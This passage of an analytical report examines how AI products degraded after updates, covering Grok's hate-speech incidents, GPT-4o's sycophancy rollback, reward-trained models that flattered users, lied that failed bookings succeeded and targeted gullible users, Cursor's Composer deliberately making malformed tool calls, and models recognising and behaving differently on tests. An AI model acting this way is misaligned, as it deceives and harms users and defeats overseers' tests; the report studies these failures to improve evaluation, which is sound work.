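One user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and concluded that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. InfoQ noted that the symptoms she described closely matched the three causes, although Anthropic had not confirmed all her claims. InfoQ also cited a Reddit user's report that the length instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", does not appear in the line Anthropic published, so the user may have found a different instruction.

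### GPT-5.2's missing thinking time

Users of GPT-5.2 Thinking could choose how long the model reasoned, with settings that included Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026, as part of its routine tuning of the live product, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for Light and Standard because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened Extended in the same update and did not restore it until 4 February.

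The mistake affected people who had asked for more reasoning. OpenAI's model log has no entry for 10 January. The company described both the intended and the accidental cuts in its entry of 4 February, so for 25 days users could not learn from the log that the meaning of "Extended" had changed.

OpenAI did not explain how it found the error or why this took so long. It wrote that it adjusts default thinking times based on "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. An accidental cut in thinking time is easy to overlook during such experiments because it would look like an improvement in response time. The loss would probably show up only in a separate test of answer quality on the Extended setting, with problems hard enough to need the extra time. OpenAI announced no new checks and said it would continue to adjust these settings.

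### Grok's two sets of bad instructions

The Grok failures were far more offensive, and they also began with a few lines of text. According to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began answering unrelated questions, including a request to confirm a baseball player's salary, by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed.

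People on X noticed almost at once because the replies were public. The behaviour stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI published its explanation late on 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. The explanation did not include the time the incident ended or the name of the person responsible.

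According to xAI, the change bypassed its review process for prompts, so it was not tested before release. In February, Grok had also briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed that too on an employee's unapproved change to the prompt (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, 2025).

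In July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI again published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that prepared posts for Grok, and the update accidentally added old instructions to the model's prompt. xAI removed and varied lines of the prompt and found three that mattered. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok tended to answer hateful posts in the same spirit.

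According to a fuller copy of the statement on a Dutch website, *Groks instructies*, xAI switched Grok off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. This was 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, which agrees with the 16 hours xAI gave. But the company also wrote that it had noticed the bad replies that morning, which means it left Grok running for at least three more hours.

Some of Grok's antisemitic answers that week fell outside the 16 hours. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok. By Sunday, more than a day before the code update, Grok had told a user that Jewish executives were behind "subversive themes" in Hollywood films, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. xAI also deliberately changed Grok's published prompt that weekend. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that the new version included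 instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

The old instructions may well explain why Grok became so much worse on 8 July, but they cannot explain an answer it gave on 6 July. Tests by the *New York Times* also suggest that xAI's deliberate edits had a strong effect. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, and that most of the changes came from simple edits to the prompt. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the edits did not give xAI complete control.

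xAI did have a test procedure. It said that it first evaluates a new model on its own and then connects it to the bot, where testers check its behaviour with the prompt and tools it will use on X. The company did not say whether it had repeated any of this for the code update of 7 July. If it tested the prompt its engineers had written, it tested a different prompt from the one the model received.

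### Worse answers and dangerous answers

In the Claude and GPT-5.2 cases, mainly the quality of answers suffered. Programmers got worse code, and people who wanted a carefully reasoned answer got a quicker one. Grok's failures were safety problems, because the bot produced propaganda and hate speech that its maker said it should never have produced.

The two kinds of loss can overlap. Claude Code changes files on people's computers, and a model that has lost the reasoning behind its earlier edits can damage a project. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice poor work in a conversation and can correct it, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed for several tasks.

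There is also little evidence on whether Claude and GPT-5.2 remained as safe as before. McAllister lists safety evaluations among the tests that did not detect the problems of August 2025. Safety may have been unaffected, or those tests may have been as insensitive as the others. Anthropic's account of the 2026 failures discusses intelligence and coding quality but gives no safety results, and OpenAI's entry on thinking time gives none either.

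In both kinds of failure, a company changed something other than the model itself, tested the change less thoroughly than a new model or not at all, and released it to the public. Anthropic's word limits and the lines that caused Grok's failure were both short instructions about style. xAI had no apparent reason to expect that an instruction to match the tone of a post would lead Grok to praise Hitler. A company that runs safety tests only on changes it considers relevant to safety would probably have skipped them for both edits.

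Grok's failures ended within hours because a single reply was enough to show that something was badly wrong, and anyone could see it. Claude's users saw the kinds of mistakes that every language model sometimes makes, and the pattern emerged only from many reports together. A decline in safety could be just as hard to notice. If a prompt edit made a chatbot slightly more likely to give dangerous medical advice in private conversations, each bad answer would seem like an ordinary error, and the problem could last for weeks, as Claude's did.

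Companies also sometimes accept worse answers for safety. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a question to Claude Fable 5 about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's own apps sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This routing worked as Anthropic intended, but it interfered with outside tests of Fable 5.

### Did the remedies work?

xAI promised three remedies in May 2025. It would publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot around the clock. The July failure tested all three less than eight weeks later.

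Publishing the prompts let journalists read the instruction about politically incorrect claims soon after xAI added it, but did not stop xAI from using it. A published prompt also may not show lines that other code adds later, as happened on 7 July. The monitoring team, if it was working, did not get the bot switched off until the afternoon. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the code update. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company that month which of the promised checks it had put in place, and whether its tests before either update had shown signs of trouble.

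After the July failure, xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had provoked the worst replies, and said it had added more monitoring and pre-release checks. Within days it had to explain new problems with Grok 4, a newer model. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. By 15 July, xAI had responded by editing the prompt again to require independent analysis (Willison, 2025). These faults had a different cause from the 7 July failure, but pre-release testers could easily have asked Grok 4 for its surname.

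Anthropic's remedies from September 2025 worked better, at least in the area they were designed for. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and was relying on more model evaluations instead.

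Anthropic says that when users complained about Claude Code in 2026, it could immediately confirm that the API and the software serving the models were working properly. The new monitoring may have helped. But this time the faults were in the product built on top, and the company's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described.

Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on every model affected by a change to the system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. The company improved its automated code review after finding that Opus 4.7, when given all the relevant code, could spot the caching bug that Opus 4.6 had missed.

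A fault in November 2026 was too easy to detect to test these measures. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that the company announced at 10:34 UTC on 27 November that it was investigating a rise in errors, and that it had deployed a fix by 10:40. Servers can automatically count failed requests but not answers that are only slightly worse.

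## When user reactions decide which model ships

Companies record how chatbot users react to answers, including slightly worse ones. A user may press thumbs up or thumbs down, complain in the next message, or stop coming back. In an A/B test, companies use this information to choose between finished versions. In training, they can turn it into a reward signal, a score used to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Both methods favor responses that users react well to, which are usually better but sometimes only more flattering.

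### The launch rule

In an A/B test, a company picks a main metric, such as the share of rated conversations that get a thumbs up, and estimates the difference between the new version and the old one. If the new version scores higher by more than chance would explain, and no guardrail metric has got worse, the company ships it.

In this invented example, a company collects 100,000 rated conversations with each version and uses failed requests as its guardrail metric.

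| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 80,000 | 81,000 |
| Failed requests | 500 | 480 |
| Conversations that encourage a delusion (not measured) | 10 | 30 |

Approval rises from 80 to 81 per cent. For two groups of n conversations with approval rates p and q, the standard error of the difference is √(p(1−p)/n + q(1−q)/n), which here is about 0.18 percentage points, so the true gain probably lies between 0.65 and 1.35 points. Failed requests also fall slightly. The company therefore ships version B, which triples the number of conversations that encourage a delusion.

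Thumbs ratings would not have revealed this harm even if every affected user had disapproved, because 30 thumbs down in 100,000 lower the approval rate by only 0.03 percentage points. If those users enjoyed their conversations, they helped version B win. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, the rates in the table would mean 150,000 harmful conversations a week instead of 50,000. A guardrail metric for delusions would help, but someone has to think of it first, and measuring such a rare harm takes far more data than measuring approval.

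Simulations have also produced a small gain in approval alongside a much larger rise in harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has tried training models on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a million examples from live traffic to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward signal for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and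 safety.

The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

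The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

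The aggressive version was the clear winner on Love reactions, with a rate of 0.128 per cent against 0.1 per cent for the baseline. The 95 per cent range for the difference was about 0.019 to 0.037 percentage points. A guardrail metric for helpfulness would have stopped it. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent drop in helpfulness. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on Love reactions.

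The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its range began at 0.0007 points, barely above zero, and Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent. But they had randomised by user, and one user can send many prompts, so the correct range is probably wider and may include zero.

Across ten earlier models, average predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the results of live tests, so Meta could estimate how users would react to a new model before anyone had used it. Han and colleagues recommend using the prediction to decide on releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. One reason for caution is that the predictor sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this problem.

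### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used a similar signal for an update to ChatGPT's default model and had to withdraw the update within days. It explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers usually test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one model. They first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then generates its own answers, and further training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

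OpenAI ran automated tests of each candidate's maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered misuse by malicious users, with some further tests on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track its progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

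The April candidate included changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

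The candidate did well in most of the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The launch process had no sycophancy test, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid the behaviour. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

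OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports of ChatGPT praising a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user wrote of having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was "proud" of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The brief also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That message may have added to the problem that training had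 created.

#### What the New York Times reported

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The standout in the A/B test was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

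The company also had Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, check HH. A member of that team said HH had seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This conflicts with OpenAI's account of what its testers raised, unless the company did not count the channel as part of the hands-on testing.

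The two accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI wrote that users were back on a version with more balanced responses. The newspaper identifies this version as GG, from late March, and reports that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the article, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

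Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The article does not attribute these cases to HH, which was the default for only a few days. Altman had already received troubling emails from users in March. The article describes a chatbot that kept agreeing with some vulnerable people through the spring and summer. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. If this account is right, the April rollback removed only the most obvious part of the problem.

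HH pleased the people in the A/B test and then caused an outcry, perhaps because users enjoyed a single compliment but tired of them over a whole weekend. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People could also see other users' conversations on social media, where flattery looks more foolish than it does in private. But the article says only that the most vocal users hated HH, and most of the others may have gone on liking it.

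#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests, better A/B tests, more weight for hands-on testing and an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can check little of this. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. OpenAI also has a mixed record on its promise to announce subtle changes. It cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and did not mention the change in its model log for 25 days.

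OpenAI's first statement also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be hard to do in training. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict from a model's answers than hearts are. It also might not have prevented the April launch. HH did well on daily return, so a company that measured satisfaction by whether people come back might have made the same choice.

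The pressure to attract users continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *New York Times*. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

After the rollback, Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was still adjusting its free default model to reduce flattery.

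### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users rewarding agreement, and experiments suggest that they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. They randomly assigned each person a model that affirmed the user's actions or one that did not. This resembles an A/B test, except that the researchers also measured how the conversation affected people.

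The sycophantic model did better on the measures a company might use. Participants rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Afterwards, they were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The effects were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people, that used imagined disputes in which an online community had judged the participant's side to be wrong. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the sycophantic group. Telling people that an AI had written the advice lowered their trust in it but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

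The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they don't show whether people would also prefer flattery to a tactful answer that gives both sides. All participants were in the United States, and the main results concern what people said they would do after one reading or conversation. But the behaviour was common in real products. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases.

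The evidence from existing training data is weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of answers. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

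Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like a live product, because its users vote on answers to their own questions. There, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries for a study of diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. If this difference holds more widely, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users are a riskier reward signal than judgements from people recruited to assess answers carefully.

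Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. This is relevant to the April update because it included changes to memory, and OpenAI reported that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Training on preferences is not the only source of sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint a short moral account and a verdict it had supposedly reached, then had a user dispute the verdict without offering new evidence. Most lineages were already giving way before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Later training raised the average rate of giving way in some lineages and lowered it in others.

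That later training largely decided which questions a model gave in on under pressure. For the released version of Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai first predicted the pattern from how models answered without pressure. Adding results from the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while adding results from a sibling model with the same base removed only 19 per cent. An update could therefore shift a model's sycophancy to questions that the company doesn't test without changing the average.

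#### Thumbs up for harmful conversations

Anthropic's feedback data suggest that users also approve of some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could give people false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

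The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and regretting it. Users can report harm with a thumbs down only if they have noticed it, and someone who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful for the chatbot's help.

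Sharma and colleagues could not compare these ratings with ratings of other answers to the same messages, so they cannot show that the harmful content itself earned the approval. They also tested a model that scores answers during training and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of answers that took judgement away from the user changed little. Such a model is safer than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

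### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on user feedback can produce a model that behaves badly with only a few people, which is harder to notice than a model that flatters everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

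In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model began to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users in a therapy-like chat wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. Both changes appeared within a few rounds.

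The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. An A/B test that averaged over all users would show high satisfaction and little sign of the harm.

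Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it instead used subtler ways to steer users away from booking.

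Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and testing this on real people would have raised its own ethical problems. Their susceptible simulated users also rewarded harm more reliably than real people might. Meta's experiment, the closest later test with real feedback, produced milder effects. Han and colleagues report a more cheerful tone and too many goodbyes, but no targeted manipulation. However, they also trained for helpfulness and safety, and mostly analysed averages across users. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a vulnerable person might be especially easy to influence. Targeted manipulation from user feedback has therefore been demonstrated in simulation, while sycophancy from such feedback has already reached hundreds of millions of people.

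### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI had weeks between updates to notice a problem. Cursor, a coding tool, has shortened the interval to hours. Its model, Composer, edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions through reinforcement learning (RL), or training with rewards.

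Companies usually train coding models in simulated programming environments. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but it is harder to simulate a programmer who gives instructions and judges the results, so Cursor uses real users. Each training cycle begins with billions of tokens from their conversations with the current checkpoint. Software in the product records how users respond, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint on benchmarks including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

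The process takes about five hours. At that pace Cursor could ship ten checkpoints in about two days, while OpenAI took forty weeks to announce ten changes to its free default model. Cursor works this quickly because it wants to train each checkpoint on data from that same checkpoint. Training on an older version's conversations makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer 2 is also a large model, with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

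Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among people who let the product choose their model. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting times by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. None of the three measures directly covers security, so an edit with a hidden security flaw counts as a success if the programmer keeps it.

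The loop also produced two kinds of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the requests Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away training examples with malformed calls, so Composer received no penalty for making one on a task it was likely to fail. According to Cursor, Composer began to do this deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed calls as bad examples.

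The other behaviour looked more benign: Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Programmers often want such questions when a request is unclear, but this reward always encouraged another one. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

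#### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the product. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

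The argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer can run a program and see it fail, but a person who asks whether a business idea is brilliant has no quick way to check the answer. Even for code, Cursor's examples give limited support. The company caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, and does not say that users complained about them.

The GPT-4o update supports one part of the argument, because within two days of the full release users had exposed a fault that OpenAI's automated tests had missed. But they did so through public complaints, while the signals OpenAI collected automatically, thumbs ratings and return visits, had favoured HH. If thumbs ratings had been the reward in a five-hour loop, they would have shaped several more checkpoints by the end of the weekend.

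Much therefore depends on whether users can recognise a bad result and whether the company records their reaction as an objection. Broken code often meets both conditions, but users often don't recognise flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described sycophantic models as objective and fair. Cursor's claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward measures what users really want, which was not the case at OpenAI.

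### Testing a model that keeps learning

Rapid training on user reactions also makes safety evaluations go out of date faster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current evaluation relies on a model's weights staying fixed between updates. In continual learning, the weights change while people use the model, so the testers' report describes a model that users no longer have.

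The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After release, some users, many of them security professionals with good reasons, object to its refusals. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. It may also pick up dangerous knowledge from legitimate discussions of security flaws. In a third scenario, it learns to recognise test-like questions and answers them more cautiously than ordinary ones.

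CodeBot is hypothetical, but Meta's results make the first scenario plausible. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and safety generally conflicted, partly because users rarely reward refusals. They needed a separate safety score to counter this, and safety still declined somewhat.

In January 2026 the Oxford essay stated that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably a long way off. Cursor's loop is an intermediate case. Each checkpoint is fixed while Cursor tests it, so the company's own results apply to the model it ships. But the tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle with every other step. If an outside team needed a week for its evaluation, Cursor could replace the model more than 30 times before the team finished.

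The essay suggests that regulators could require a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the tested version, or make developers log what a model has learned from its users. Developers could also separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning, though this would be difficult with current models, because the same weights serve many purposes. The essay also proposes monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusal after every update, which might reveal damage before the model's answers change, but it acknowledges that mature tools for this do not exist.

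Testing more often is the obvious alternative, but a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the evaluators' questions and get better at passing the test without becoming safer. A company can keep its own test questions out of the training data, but outside evaluators who use ordinary accounts have to rely on the company to exclude theirs.

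## Testing an update before users see it

Cursor checks its benchmarks for regressions before it deploys a new checkpoint. The simplest method is to compare the average scores of the old and new versions on the same test. But two versions can have the same average and still treat many requests differently. In this invented example, each version handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
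|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The outcome differs for 100 requests, or 10 per cent. It improved for 50 of them and got worse for the other 50, or 5 per cent of all requests each. The change in the average is the share that improved minus the share that got worse, which is zero here. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell whether the share that got worse was zero, 10 per cent or anything in between.

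*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), who call these losses "negative flips" and found that they can occur even when the average improves. For safety, a gain on one request may not make up for a loss on another. If the new version stops refusing 50 harmless chemistry questions and starts answering 50 questions about making a weapon, its average score on a refusal test stays the same.

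Some outcomes would change without any update, because a language model's output is partly random. If a version had a 90 per cent chance of success on every request, two runs of it would have different outcomes on 18 per cent of requests (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and half of those would seem to have got worse. This share is lower when some requests are reliably easy and others reliably hard. Testers can measure it by running the old version twice, then check whether switching to the new version changes more outcomes than rerunning the old one.

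Using the same requests for both versions also makes small changes in the average easier to detect. With a separate set of 1,000 requests for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points. With a shared set of 1,000, it depends on how many outcomes changed. In the table, 100 changed, so the standard error is √100/1,000, or 1 point. If only 20 had changed, ten in each direction, it would be less than half a point.

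The test also has to stay the same. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The same day, it said it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the updated versions. Without these new results, a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and a later model would have mixed changes in the model with changes in the test.

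### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A comparison reveals changes only on the requests that a company chooses to test. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. These results show how a model handles difficult cases, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The prompts may also miss new faults, since testers chose them because they exposed faults in older models.

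*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to fill this gap. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next answer in each, and count how often it misbehaves.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying details. For each conversation, the researchers picked one user message at random and deleted everything after it. The candidate model then answered that message.

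GPT-5 Thinking graded each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate speech or reinforcing a delusion. The other nine mostly concern honesty, for instance whether the model invents a web search result. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list.

The researchers use the share of bad answers in the simulation as their forecast. If the grader finds harassment in 20 of 100,000 simulated answers, the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 answers after release. Once the model is public, the researchers grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

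Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that someone is testing it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the material from each group of traditional tests as a test. It labelled only 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, often ones where users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from the traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. For simulated conversations, these rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

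### How good were the forecasts?

The strictest trial was for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers. The old rate is for GPT-5.2, which GPT-5.4 replaced.

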